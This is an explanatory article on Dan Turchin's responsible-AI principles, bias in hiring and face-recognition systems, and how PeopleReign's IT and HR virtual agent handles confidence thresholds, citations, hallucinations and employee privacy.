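# Dan Turchin on responsible AI, bias and trust in enterprise systems

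## Who Dan Turchin is and what he means by responsible AI

Dan Turchin is a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur. He runs PeopleReign, a company that sells AI for answering employees' IT and HR requests, and hosts a weekly podcast, "AI and the Future of Work". Since at least 2021 he has used interviews, conference talks and occasional articles to argue for what he calls responsible AI. He uses the term to mean, roughly, building and using AI so that the people it affects can know about its decisions, understand them and get them corrected. His specific requirements have varied from year to year. He stated most of them in conversation, but some appear only in summaries by his company or a podcast's staff, which may not use his wording.

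### Career, company and commercial interest

Turchin studied at Stanford and started out as an industrial engineer at Disney, designing theme-park experiences. According to PeopleReign's *How AI Can Make Work Feel Less Like Work* (2026), he noticed there how much working time went to administration. Bytes and Banter's *Dan Turchin of PeopleReign* (2024), episode notes from a podcast for IT support staff, has the fullest list of his later jobs. He co-founded Aeroprise in 2000 and ran it until BMC Software bought it in 2010. He also held senior product jobs at BigPanda, the security firm AccelOps, and ServiceNow, whose software large companies use to track IT requests.

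Astound, which Turchin founded with Naghi Prasad, was the closest forerunner of his present company, PeopleReign, because it also automated employees' requests. VentureBeat's *Astound launches to automate employee service requests with AI* named McDonald's and Adidas as early customers, and Anderson (2019), in *How Enterprise Software Company Astound Uses AI To Improve Employee Service*, put its total funding at $27 million. Turchin later ran InsightFinder, which applies AI to IT operations, and then PeopleReign. His podcast, AI and the Future of Work, began before he worked at PeopleReign, and its episode *Doug Tedder, ITSM Expert* (2019) introduces him as Astound's co-founder. By November 2026, PeopleReign's *AI and the Future of Work* page had reached episode 413.

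Employee-service software does part of a help desk's work. Turchin explained it to Software Engineering Daily, a podcast for programmers, in September 2021, using the example of an employee who can't print a document. She writes to a virtual agent, a program that answers requests in conversation and can carry out tasks, through Slack, Teams, email or text message. Because she has signed in, the program can look up where she is, which printer she should use and whether she already has a ticket open about the problem. It then takes her through the likely fixes. If they fail, or she loses patience, she can ask for a person at the help desk, who can see the conversation so far. HR requests work the same way, though they are mostly questions about pay, time off and benefits.

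The appeal to employers is largely lower costs. Turchin cited an industry figure of $22 to $25 for every call to an outsourced help desk, and estimated that about 65% of incoming issues were good candidates for automation. When the product went on general sale six months later, PeopleReign (2022) made the stronger claim that customers cut their ticket volume by 65%. The company raised $4 million around the time of that release. PeopleReign (2024) later reported that its recurring revenue had grown 600% in a year.

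Turchin therefore sells the kind of system whose standards he proposes. He also invests in more than 30 AI companies, according to Constellation Research's *Daniel Turchin*. The podcast has commercial ties to Freshworks, which also sells IT service software and announced a partnership with PeopleReign in November 2025. Freshworks' chief people officer was later a guest on the show, and the PeopleReign page for that episode carries a Freshworks promotion. These ties don't make his principles wrong, but when he advises employers to choose narrow, configurable products over general-purpose chatbots, he is recommending the kind of product his company sells.

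### "Math plus data"

His most complete early statement is a 2021 interview with the futurist Mark van Rijmenam, in *Why Data Rights Will Be The New Civil Rights*. In it, Turchin deliberately played AI down as "math plus data" and argued that science fiction has taught people to see a mind in the machine. In his view, math plus data is a long way from a sentient being, so the people who build AI have to supply the ethical rules themselves. And because AI depends on data, they should examine that data for bias before they deploy anything.

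He has kept this idea, though his wording has been inconsistent. According to the notes for a July 2020 episode of his podcast, in Metacast's *Special round table edition* (2020), the episode explains why "artificial" describes current AI better than "intelligent". A year later he told Software Engineering Daily that he didn't think there was "anything artificial about it", because good AI makes people smarter. By January 2026 he was again urging people to focus on the artificial part and to think of AI as "math and statistics at scale", according to PeopleReign's account of his appearance on the podcast Aithos. That March, *Neither Utopia Nor Dystopia*, an issue of the newsletter for his podcast AI and the Future of Work, included his advice to write "math" instead of "AI" wherever a writer might be tempted to treat the software as a person.

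Turchin does not always follow the advice in his own wording. PeopleReign's *When Your Colleague's a Bot* reports that he called an October 2025 keynote "Human-first leadership… when your colleague's a bot". A few months later, he criticised companies for giving AI systems names and birthdays.

A more serious difficulty is that Turchin has at times treated the formula, which describes what AI is made of, as evidence of what AI can do. In the 2021 interview he put AI's general intelligence at about the level of an earthworm. In a 2024 essay under his byline, which the company has republished as PeopleReign's *Virtual Agent Governance*, he wrote that large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) lack reasoning skills because they only match patterns. Both judgements are out of date. By late 2026 general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled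 person a day or more. Those models are still mathematics applied to data, so the formula remains accurate, but it gives no reason to expect little of AI. The case for keeping people responsible has to rest on something other than AI's lack of intelligence.

### A definition of AI ethics, and three principles

Turchin told van Rijmenam that algorithms already help decide who gets a loan, a job, a cheaper insurance premium or a seat on a plane, often without the person knowing. He defined AI ethics as a framework for communicating when a machine has made a decision, understanding how the machine made it, and judging the consequences if the data was bad or the algorithm flawed.

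This definition is mostly about information. It doesn't say what makes a decision right, apparently on purpose, since Turchin said AI is "terrible at knowing what is fair" and called fairness a subjective term. He prefers a standard that people can check. But someone may know exactly when, how and on what data a machine turned her down and still have no way to change the result. His three principles of responsible AI partly address this weakness. An everyday case makes them easier to follow than his examples of loans and flights, so suppose an employee asks for the last week of December off and the HR system refuses.

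**AI must be transparent.** Turchin says "we need to know when automated decisions are made on our behalf". If software refused an employee's leave request, the refusal would have to be labelled as automated so that she does not mistake it for her manager's decision. Fuller transparency would also mean telling her what data the system used, such as her leave balance and the team calendar.

**AI must be predictable.** The same input should give the same output. An employee who asks the same question on Monday and Tuesday should get the same answer if nothing in her record or the calendar has changed, and so should a colleague in the same position. Predictability doesn't guarantee decent treatment, because a system that turned down every part-time worker would also be predictable.

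**AI must be configurable.** Turchin said this means the people affected should be able to run their own sensitivity analyses, changing one input to see how the output changes. The employee could try different dates, or the same dates with a full-time contract, to find out whether the dates or the contract type led to the refusal. The word "configurable" suggests that somebody can then correct the system, and Turchin did say that people can undo whatever AI does wrong because people control it. He did not say who in a company would have to make the correction, or how soon.

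The principles depend on one another. The right to test a decision, for example, loses much of its value if the system is unpredictable, because a sensitivity analysis only works on a predictable one. If the leave software gives varying answers to identical requests, the employee who changes her contract type and gets a yes cannot tell whether the contract made the difference or the software just happened to answer differently the second time.

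Van Rijmenam proposed a fourth principle on the spot: AI should explain itself in plain language. Explainability, the ability to say why a system gave a particular output, differs from transparency. The employee would learn through transparency that software refused her and that it looked at her contract, but she would need explainability to learn that the contract was the reason. Turchin wanted public scorecards and ways to enforce them, and had just said that calling for explainable AI didn't "go far enough". He nonetheless had explainability on his own list within the year.

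### How the list changed

Turchin has restated his requirements several times since. He gave one version to Software Engineering Daily in September 2021. His bylined essay first appeared through the Forbes Technology Council in May 2024, and Turchin (2024) summarized it in a short post. Products That Count lists his principles in the notes to an episode of its Product Talk podcast that PeopleReign reposted in 2024. The most recent version is in the Aithos interview, published in a company post on 19 January 2026.

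| Version | Whose words | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| van Rijmenam, 2021 | Turchin, in a transcript | Transparent, predictable, configurable |
| Software Engineering Daily, September 2021 | Turchin, in a transcript | Privacy; telling employees that they face a virtual agent; transparent and explainable decisions ("no black boxes"); configurable settings |
| Forbes essay (PeopleReign), May 2024 | Turchin, under his byline | Caution with general-purpose language models; skills that stay off until the employer approves them; a preference for taking action over answering questions |
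| Product Talk (Products That Count), reposted 2024 | The podcast's notes | Transparency, explainability, mitigating bias, an "open box" |
| Aithos (PeopleReign), January 2026 | The company's write-up, with quotations | An hour on responsible use for every hour of design |

Nearly all of these versions include openness about decisions, and every version from September 2021 on includes explainability, except the Forbes essay. Bias was a concern from the start and later became a separate heading. Privacy came with a large qualification. Turchin told Software Engineering Daily that employers can normally read what employees write to the virtual agent, and that he would advise employees against asking it a question they wouldn't want HR to see.

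Predictability is missing from the lists in Software Engineering Daily, Product Talk and Aithos, but the Forbes essay repeats the 2021 wording almost exactly: "The same inputs must reliably generate the same outputs." Turchin demanded predictability of all AI in 2021, and by 2024 he was using it to help employers decide whether to use AI for a task at all. He recommends ordinary fixed-rule automation for picking one of three approved phone plans or switching on a security badge, arguing that AI agents would only add variability. That is sensible advice, and probably more realistic than asking a language model never to vary. His emphasis has moved from preventing errors to catching them. By November 2025 his advice in UC Today's *The AI Risk Mitigation Playbook for IT Leaders* (2025) was to "assume that AI will make mistakes", and the Aithos list includes automated accuracy checks and plans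 for unexpected outcomes.

"Configurable" remained one of Turchin's principles for a while, but who would do the configuring changed. When he spoke with van Rijmenam, the people affected by a decision were to run the sensitivity analysis. When he spoke with Software Engineering Daily, at most a few months later, "sensitivity analysis" meant a feature of PeopleReign's console. It shows the customer's system administrator how many more questions the virtual agent would answer if a setting were changed, and how many of them it would answer less well. "Configurable" now covers controls such as the confidence thresholds below which the virtual agent must not answer. An administrator can do a good deal of good with these controls, but the employee whose holiday was refused has no access to them. The 2021 principle gave her a way to test the decision herself, and none of the later versions restores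 it. The Forbes essay completes the change of audience, since all three of its principles are advice to the organisation that buys the software.

The hour-for-hour rule in the Aithos interview is also for organisations. For every hour spent designing an AI system, Turchin wants at least an hour on its responsible use. PeopleReign's write-up divides the work into five parts:

- understanding the data chain of custody, which is a record of where data came from, who owns it and where it has gone
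- anticipating bias hidden in the training data
- building automated accuracy checks
- keeping decisions explainable
- planning for unexpected outcomes

The idea behind the rule dates back to at least 2021, when Turchin told van Rijmenam that builders should always ask what could go wrong. Products That Count recorded the same advice in its notes to an earlier Product Talk episode, along with his remark that guidelines are helpful but don't enforce themselves. A time budget is at least easier to check than a guideline, because a manager can see whether the schedule includes the hours. But it only measures effort, and a team can spend the time and still miss the bias. PeopleReign says it develops its own products on this framework but gives no figures for the time this takes.

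Turchin has recently extended disclosure from machines to the people who use them. At the October 2025 keynote he asked the audience to take an "AI Leadership Pledge", a promise to share "openly and enthusiastically" when and how AI improved their work. PeopleReign presents the pledge as a way to celebrate innovation and give managers the facts they need for sensible policies, and insists that no employee should suffer for using modern tools. The pledge asks employees to tell their employer when a machine has helped them, whereas in 2021 Turchin wanted employees to be told when a machine had made a decision about them. Whether it is safe for employees to disclose their AI use depends on how their employer treats those who do, which a pledge signed by employees cannot determine.

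## How bias enters AI and how Turchin would find it

Turchin's account of bias starts with records of past decisions. A lender, for example, might have ten years of loan applications on file, along with its staff's decision on each. A developer uses these records to train a model, which learns what the approved applications had in common and scores new applicants by how closely they resemble past borrowers. If staff used to turn down people from certain neighbourhoods, the model will give applicants from those neighbourhoods lower scores too, even though no one programmed it to. Turchin told van Rijmenam that algorithms predict risk from data about "historical decisions and the results of those decisions".

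This explains his remark that AI is great at telling us what is popular and terrible at knowing what is fair. "Popular" here means common in the data. A model can learn that most of a company's engineers have been men, but that pattern doesn't show whether women had a fair chance at the job.

He later shortened the point to the slogan that AI is "perfectly designed to replicate human bias". The newsletter of his podcast, AI and The Future of Work, attributed the line to him in *Who Is Really In Control?* in about March 2025, and he repeated it in the Aithos interview. By then he had different data in mind, and in PeopleReign's write-up of that interview he compares AI to something sent out to "memorize the internet", where much is accurate and some is "pretty scary". The change matters because an employer can examine its own hiring records but usually can't examine the text used to train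 a language model it rents from someone else.

Past decisions are only one source of bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three kinds. Systemic bias, the kind Turchin describes, comes from institutions whose normal practices favour some groups. Statistical bias arises when the data doesn't represent the people the system will be used on. Human bias covers the errors people make when they design a system or interpret its output.

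### His four examples

Turchin gave van Rijmenam several examples of AI going wrong. He was talking off the cuff, and some of the details slipped.

Amazon's hiring tool fits Turchin's account best. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based his Reuters report on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built 500 models to rate job applicants and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years. Most of those résumés came from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

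Turchin said the tool recommended "white males" because they had had the most success in Amazon's engineering jobs. Dastin reported bias against women but nothing about race. The models also learned from applicants' résumés, rather than specifically from people who had done well in the job. The tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of posts, too. Turchin said that Amazon "stopped using" it, but the extent of its use is disputed. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the rankings but didn't rely solely on them, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates".

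The story of Jared is harder to verify. Turchin credited it to a book by the AI humorist Janelle Shane: a hedge fund used AI for selection and found that people named Jared who played lacrosse tended to do best there. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), an economics paper, cites the case as an anecdotal press account of an audit of one résumé-screening model, which found that the two variables the model favoured most were the name Jared and high-school lacrosse. OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination* gives much the same account, and neither mentions a hedge fund. Turchin's wording also makes it sound as if Jareds really were better at the work, but an audit of a model can only show what the model rewards. *Hiring as Exploration* suggests that a model might reward lacrosse because social class or "cultural fit" has helped people get hired in the past.

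Turchin first called the software in the face-recognition test a Facebook product, though a moment later he referred to "Amazon recognition". It was Amazon's Rekognition, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran the test. According to the ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, its staff searched 25,000 public arrest photos for the face of every member of the House and Senate. The software matched 28 members to photos of other people. Turchin had the number right, but he left out the racial pattern that makes this a case of bias as well as error. According to Connecticut Public (2018), people of colour made up 39% of the false matches and 20% of Congress. The software therefore misidentified roughly one in ten members of colour and one in twenty-five of the rest.

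The ACLU had used Amazon's default confidence threshold of 80%, so the software reported a match whenever its confidence score was at least that high. An Amazon spokesperson objected in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), saying that 80% is acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs but that Amazon guides police to use 95% or more. Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, then put the figure for police at 99%. Amazon also reran the test on a larger dataset and said the misidentification rate fell to zero. The ACLU replied that Amazon's website showed an 80% score for "Face-Based User Verification".

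Amazon had a fair point about what the software could do at a stricter setting, but the ACLU tested the default, which plenty of customers will keep. The case also fits Turchin's theory poorly, because the software didn't learn from anyone's past decisions about members of Congress. Uneven accuracy across faces is a more likely cause of the errors, and whoever sets the threshold decides how many get through.

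His remaining example was IBM's Watson at the MD Anderson Cancer Center. Turchin said $62 million went into a cancer-detection system that frequently misdiagnosed cases and performed far worse than humans. He cited no source, so the misdiagnoses remain his allegation. The example describes inaccuracy rather than bias, since he doesn't claim that the system served any one group of patients worse than another.

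### What his remedies would catch

Turchin would address bias mostly before launch, by examining the data, asking what could go wrong and building automated accuracy checks. He also wants people other than developers and data scientists to vet the system. If a bank automates its loan decisions, he says, everyone involved in the loan process should know how AI affects the customers.

Some of this would have helped in his own examples. Counting the résumés behind Amazon's tool could have shown that most came from men, and a recruiter might have recognised lacrosse as a sign of social class where a programmer saw a useful predictor. Finding the bias doesn't remove it, though. Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. Schwartz and colleagues also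 warn against assuming that human awareness or control will fix bias, because much of it is unconscious.

Accuracy checks depend on what counts as a right answer. If a company checks its screening model against its recruiters' past choices, a model that copies the recruiters' prejudices will score well. An overall figure can also hide who is affected by the errors. Rekognition wrongly matched about 5% of Congress, and that result looks much worse when the errors are broken down by race.

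### Testing one applicant at a time

Turchin's most distinctive remedy is sensitivity analysis. Suppose a company screens applicants for an accounting job with software that scores them out of 100 and passes anyone who gets at least 60. Maria gets 54. She changes her postcode, and her score stays the same. She then restores the postcode and changes "plays lacrosse" from no to yes, and her score rises to 63. She has found an input that shouldn't affect who gets an accounting job, and the company can remove it.

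Suppose the company does so, and removes sex from the data as well. Its new model passes everyone who has never been out of work for more than six months. A hundred men and a hundred women apply. Forty of the men and seventy of the women have had a break that long, many of the women to look after children, so sixty men and thirty women pass.

Maria fails again. Changing her sex from female to male doesn't alter the result, because the model no longer uses sex. The software passes that test for bias even though the career break is acting as a proxy, an input that carries information about something the model isn't given. If Maria thinks to change the break, her result will flip and she'll know what counted against her. But she can't tell from her own case that the rule turns away far more women than men, because that requires someone to count how many of each it rejects.

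*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives a similar hypothetical, in which an employer's algorithm picks 60 men and 40 women when it uses applicants' undergraduate majors, and equal numbers when it doesn't. Comparing the two versions is also a sensitivity analysis, but it covers the whole applicant pool and requires access to the model and every applicant's data.

US regulators judge such counts by a rule of thumb called the four-fifths guideline. Schwartz and colleagues quote the guideline, under which federal enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In Maria's case the women's rate is 30% and the men's 60%, so the ratio is 0.5. At least 48 women would have had to pass to bring it up to 0.8. The gap is also too large to put down to chance. The usual test for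 comparing two proportions gives a value of about 4.3, and anything above 1.96 counts as statistically significant.

A ratio below four-fifths is evidence of unlawful discrimination but doesn't prove it by itself. Courts also differ on whether a gap has to be large as well as statistically significant. The wider legal theory, that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful because of its effects, came under scrutiny in a 2025 executive order, and its future was still unclear in mid-2026. Whatever the courts decide, the calculation can still be used to find bias.

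Turchin has come close to asking for this kind of count. He praised San Francisco, Portland and Boston for banning police use of face recognition, at least until someone can verify that it won't "disproportionately impact underrepresented communities". He also proposed an open forum, perhaps built on a blockchain, where anyone affected by automated decisions could share their experiences. If enough of Maria's fellow applicants joined it and gave their sex, the gap might show up. But he never made comparing groups one of his principles, and an applicant's right to test her own result can't replace that comparison.

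### Bias in recent hiring models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran what amounts to Maria's test on 14 language models. They made pairs of job applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model received 24,024 pairs across about 6,000 real entry-level job postings.

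The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, passed white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. An earlier field experiment with real employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though the two smallest gaps are not significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested for differences by sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

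These results count against the claim that AI is "perfectly designed to replicate human bias". Most of the newer models were biased in the opposite direction to the historical bias. Gao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, but their experiment didn't test that explanation. Only one of their models dates from 2023, so the claim of a reversal depends heavily on that model. They also asked for one-word answers with no reasoning, and commercial hiring products may not work that way. Still, an employer who assumes that AI will repeat the old prejudice could look for bias in the wrong direction.

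The same data shows that a single applicant could have learned little by swapping the name on their own application. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both members of a pair the same answer in about 94% of cases, so most applicants would have seen no change. Among the 1,396 pairs where the name did matter, the model favored the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, so an applicant could have seen the opposite of the overall pattern.

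*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found proxies operating in real hiring. The study covered about 4.2 million applications, made between 2018 and 2022, that went through models from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, and each model compared their play with that of at least 50 people already doing the job. These were not language models, and they never saw a name, race or sex. Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each one.

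Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes the four-fifths guideline. Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, as they argue US guidelines require. About 11% of positions failed the guideline for Black applicants, and 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Fewer than half of applicants had stated their race, so the real extent of the problem is probably greater.

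Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the games were probably picking up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race, though the study has no causal evidence for this. She gave the example of a game in which players pop balloons to measure their tolerance for risk, since someone at the poverty line sees risk differently. She also suspected that the existing employees used to train the models weren't very diverse. If so, this would be the mechanism Turchin describes, even though the data contained no résumés.

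Bana advises employers to let a random selection of applicants through regardless of the software's recommendation and see how they do. Checking the model's accuracy against those results would be better than checking it against the employer's own past choices, because the results would include some people the model would have rejected.

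## How PeopleReign's products apply the principles

PeopleReign's virtual agent mostly answers questions and carries out small tasks, so it has less power over people than software that screens job applicants. But Turchin has more control over it than over any other system, which makes it a fair place to look for his principles in practice. He described it most fully to Software Engineering Daily (2021), more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

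### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee called Priya wants to know whether her company's health plan pays for counselling. She signs in to Teams and types her question to the virtual agent.

As with the printer request, the software can identify Priya and her location when she signs in. Turchin said it can also look up her role and avoid pointing her to anything she isn't allowed to use. Her location might matter most here, because employers often have different health plans in different countries.

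The software then draws on two structured vocabularies, which Turchin calls ontologies. All customers share the lower one, which comes largely from public material such as Office 365 documentation and Reddit forums. The upper one comes from the customer's own data, and its answers override the generic ones. If public websites suggest that health plans usually cover ten counselling sessions but Priya's employer covers six, the virtual agent should tell her six.

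The software produces a confidence score along with its most likely answer. If the score falls below the customer's threshold, the virtual agent says it isn't sure and offers to bring in a live agent, or passes the question to another virtual agent with the right training. Turchin's example was an employee who asks an IT virtual agent what's on the cafeteria menu. Live agents receive the conversation so far, whether the virtual agent offers the transfer or the employee asks for it.

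Turchin wanted stricter thresholds for riskier subjects. For mental-health questions he suggested, as an off-the-cuff example, that the virtual agent shouldn't answer below 85%. He saw less at stake in a question about the dates of open enrolment, the yearly window for choosing benefits. He reasoned that a wrong answer is "worse than useless". An employee who installs the wrong antivirus patch may expose her laptop to malware, whereas one who gets no answer can still call the help desk.

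PeopleReign also sells software for the live agent who takes over. *Better IT service through AI* (2022), PeopleReign's success story about an unnamed reinsurance company, describes software that routes each ticket by skills, location and workload, then shows the live agent material from ten data sources. When the agent pins the right answer to the ticket, the software learns from that choice. It will also learn from a bad choice, so the quality of later answers depends partly on how carefully busy staff choose.

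### Setting the threshold

Turchin said that PeopleReign tunes its models using precision and recall, two standard measures in machine learning. Precision is the number of right answers divided by the total number of answers given. Recall is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions the system could have answered correctly.

Take an invented month in which employees ask 1,000 questions, 800 of which the system could answer correctly.

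| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 700 | 500 |
| Right answers | 630 | 490 |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 10 |
| Precision | 90% | 98% |
| Recall | 79% | 61% |
| Requests sent to a live agent | 300 | 500 |

The high threshold prevents 60 wrong answers but sends 200 more requests to people, and the software would have answered 140 of those correctly. At the $22 a call that Turchin quoted for an outsourced help desk, the extra requests cost $4,400, or about $73 for each wrong answer avoided. A failed password reset probably does less than $73 of damage, since the employee can try again or ring the help desk. Telling Priya that her plan doesn't cover counselling when it does could do her far more harm. Turchin's idea of varying the threshold by subject therefore makes sense, provided the software correctly recognises the subject.

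PeopleReign's console gives the customer's administrator a lever to control this trade-off. In Turchin's example, moving it one notch might get 8% more questions answered, with "an additional two percent of those questions" answered less well. He didn't make clear what the 2% is a share of, which an administrator would need to know before moving the lever. If the virtual agent currently answers 500 questions, 8% more means 40 extra answers. Two percent of those 40 is less than one poor answer, which almost any employer would accept. But 2% of all 540 is about 11 poor answers, equal to more than a quarter of the gain.

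### What later releases added

Most of the information about features added since then comes from PeopleReign's own announcements. Several of these features serve transparency or explainability. In December 2023, PeopleReign announced that its virtual agent would now cite its sources, so Priya could open the benefits policy and read the clause herself (*Introducing SupportGPT for employee service*, 2023). The same release added content syncing, which picks up changes in the customer's documents, mainly to keep answers accurate. Priya may therefore correctly get a different answer next month if the policy has changed. In summer 2025, the company added status messages that show employees what the virtual agent has done so far and which alternatives it has considered (PeopleReign, 2025).

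Other features make the product more configurable. The autumn 2025 release from PeopleReign (2025) let customers limit search results to documents the employee has permission to read. This protects confidential material, but only if the organisation turns it on. In June 2026, PeopleReign (2026) introduced Workflows, a visual canvas on which administrators lay out processes such as onboarding. Workflows should also help with predictability, because administrators choose the steps in advance. The accompanying Action Script Assistant writes integration scripts from a plain-language description and asks follow-up questions to avoid syntax errors. A script without syntax errors can still reset the wrong person's account, so someone needs to test it before it goes live.

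The autumn 2025 release also introduced the Helpfulness Score, which rates the virtual agent's handling of each conversation topic from 0 to 10 and marks anything from 0 to 4 as needing attention. It resembles the automated accuracy checks on Turchin's recent lists, but in 2021 he said the system should only "get credit" once the employee confirms that her problem is fixed. The Helpfulness Score is instead "AI-driven", and PeopleReign did not explain whether the employee's verdict counts towards it. The scoring model could give a high score to an answer that is fluent but wrong.

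In its spring 2026 release, PeopleReign (2026) let administrators choose the virtual agent's name and personality, although only months earlier Turchin had criticised companies for naming their AI. Some customers like the practice. The domain-name company Tucows already had a customer-support chatbot called Bessie when it chose PeopleReign to run the next version, according to a success story from PeopleReign (2026). Tucows also insisted that customers could still reach a live agent.

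None of these announcements mentions checking whether the virtual agent serves some groups of employees worse than others. Since spring 2026, customers have been able to compare its performance in Slack and in Teams. Comparing its performance for, say, native and non-native English speakers would be much closer to a test for bias.

### Confidence, citations and repeatability

How well a threshold works depends on whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. With perfect calibration, about 85 of every 100 answers scored 85% are correct, so answers just above Turchin's 85% threshold will still be wrong about one time in seven. If the system is overconfident and only 70 of those 100 answers are right, employees will get twice as many errors at that score as the administrator expected.

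Calibration is especially hard for language models because they build an answer by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, and likely text isn't always true. Do and colleagues (2025) describe how models present made-up information with confidence, while users tend to trust them too much. Participants in their study found it easier to check an answer's accuracy in one visual style than with no styling. Styling can therefore help the reader, but Turchin described the confidence score only as something the customer uses to decide whether the virtual agent answers, and he didn't say that employees see it.

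PeopleReign doesn't mention confidence thresholds in its announcements of these later features, and it doesn't publish figures on how well its scores are calibrated. A customer could check the calibration by having staff grade a few hundred answers and comparing their grades with the scores.

The December 2023 release also claimed that customers could automate routine work "without risking hallucinations", the field's term for made-up answers. Limiting a model to supplied documents reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. In *An Explication and Classroom Field Study*, Bailenson and colleagues (2026) had 89 students spend ten weeks using an assistant built on their course materials and logging its "egregiously wrong answers". The assistant produced more than twice as many hallucinations when it could also draw on ChatGPT's general knowledge as when it had to stick to the course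 materials.

This evidence supports Turchin's rule that company content should override shared content, and suggests that for some subjects the software should use only company content, although this lowers recall. PeopleReign's *Industry Analyst Praises Deflection Genius for Bringing Clarity to Virtual Agent Performance* describes a virtual agent that couldn't solve a problem because the customer had no article about it and had blocked internet searches. The administrator's tool showed both reasons, so the customer could write the missing article and leave the block in place.

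Citing a source doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from it. The virtual agent might link to the right policy and tell Priya that she gets ten sessions, when the policy gives ten only to full-time staff. She would have to read the policy to notice the mistake, though a virtual agent is meant largely to save her that trouble. Citations also explain answers better than they explain decisions. If software refuses her leave, a link to the leave policy won't show her which of her details led to the refusal. Since June 2026, customers have been able to configure how citations work for each document, so what Priya can check depends partly on her employer.

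Predictability may be the hardest principle to meet. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers can turn the randomness off, but tiny rounding differences can still change the result. Changes in wording are harmless if the substance stays the same, but it matters if Priya hears "six sessions" on Monday and "ten" on Tuesday.

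PeopleReign's suppliers add another source of variation. The company's summer 2025 release reroutes work when "external LLM providers" are slow or unavailable. This keeps the service running, but if the backup is a different model, Priya's answer could depend on whether a supplier had an outage that morning. A customer can test for this by asking the same questions repeatedly, including on the backup.

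Turchin's 2021 claim that configurable thresholds leave "zero likelihood that the system will go rogue" is far too strong. If going rogue includes giving wrong answers, the high threshold in the invented month still let ten of them through. If he meant unauthorised actions, a confidence score is the wrong safeguard, because software can assign a high score to a harmful action. Limits on what the virtual agent may do, such as his later rule that skills stay off until the employer approves them, would protect a customer better. His advice in UC Today to assume that AI will make mistakes also fits his product better than the 2021 claim does. In spring 2026, PeopleReign added a column to Deflection Genius, its tool for reviewing conversations, that marks those interrupted by a system error.

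### The 65% figure

Turchin's original 65% was only the share of issues that were good candidates for automation, not how many the software resolves. PeopleReign (2024) repeated its stronger claim of a 65% cut in tickets for its winter release, without explaining how it measured the reduction. It used the figure again when it announced the Freshworks partnership, and also claimed a 90% lower cost per issue. By January 2026 the company's home page, *Meet the world's smartest virtual agent for IT and HR employee service* (PeopleReign, 2026), gave the reduction as 60%.

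Results from individual customers vary. An unnamed chief information officer at a Fortune 100 company says in PeopleReign's *Meet the most intelligent IT and HR virtual agent* that the product cut call volume by 65%. The reinsurance company reported 45%, but it was still planning to introduce the virtual agent for chat and email, so that figure doesn't cover those channels. Another executive, quoted in the autumn 2025 release, reported "deflecting 23% more tickets" but didn't give the starting level.

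No independent evaluation of the 65% figure appears to exist. The nearest thing to an academic account is *PeopleReign Inc* (Krishnan, 2025), a University of Michigan teaching case. Its developers worked with Turchin, and PeopleReign approved the text before publication. It carries a notice against using it as a source of primary data. G2's *PeopleReign Reviews & Product Details* has three customer reviews, which the site considers too few for buying insight, and none measures how many requests the software resolved. Another version of the page, *PeopleReign Reviews*, labels one review as invited by the seller and written for an incentive.

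A better test would be to introduce the virtual agent in some offices before others and compare them. The comparison would need to include problems solved as well as tickets, because ticket numbers also fall when employees give up asking for help.

### Who can read the conversation and change the settings

Software Engineering Daily's interviewer raised the case of an employee who is thinking of leaving and would rather ask a machine about her rights than alert a person. Turchin said the system keeps every transcript for the organisation to review unless the customer configures it differently, and that HR's live agents can see almost anything the virtual agent can tell the employee. He therefore advised against asking it anything an employee would want to hide from HR.

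The advice is sensible, but it can reduce privacy in cases like his mental-health example. A strict threshold sends more of those questions to live agents, together with the conversation so far. This protects Priya from a wrong answer about counselling but makes it more likely that someone in HR learns she asked. The virtual agent offers the hand-off before making it, so she can decline.

Reading transcripts has since become easier. The autumn 2025 release added employees' names, email addresses and full conversations to a weekly report for administrators. That winter, PeopleReign (2025) introduced a viewer that replays an entire conversation with one click, and the spring 2026 dashboard lets administrators move from overall figures to individual transcripts. PeopleReign presents these features as ways to find where the virtual agent falls short. But someone improving the benefits pages needs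 to know that employees ask about counselling, and usually doesn't need to know which employees asked. Turchin wrote in his essay on the summer 2026 release that the company's AI is "not spying on employees". That may well be the intention, but an employer who wanted to monitor its staff could use the same reports.

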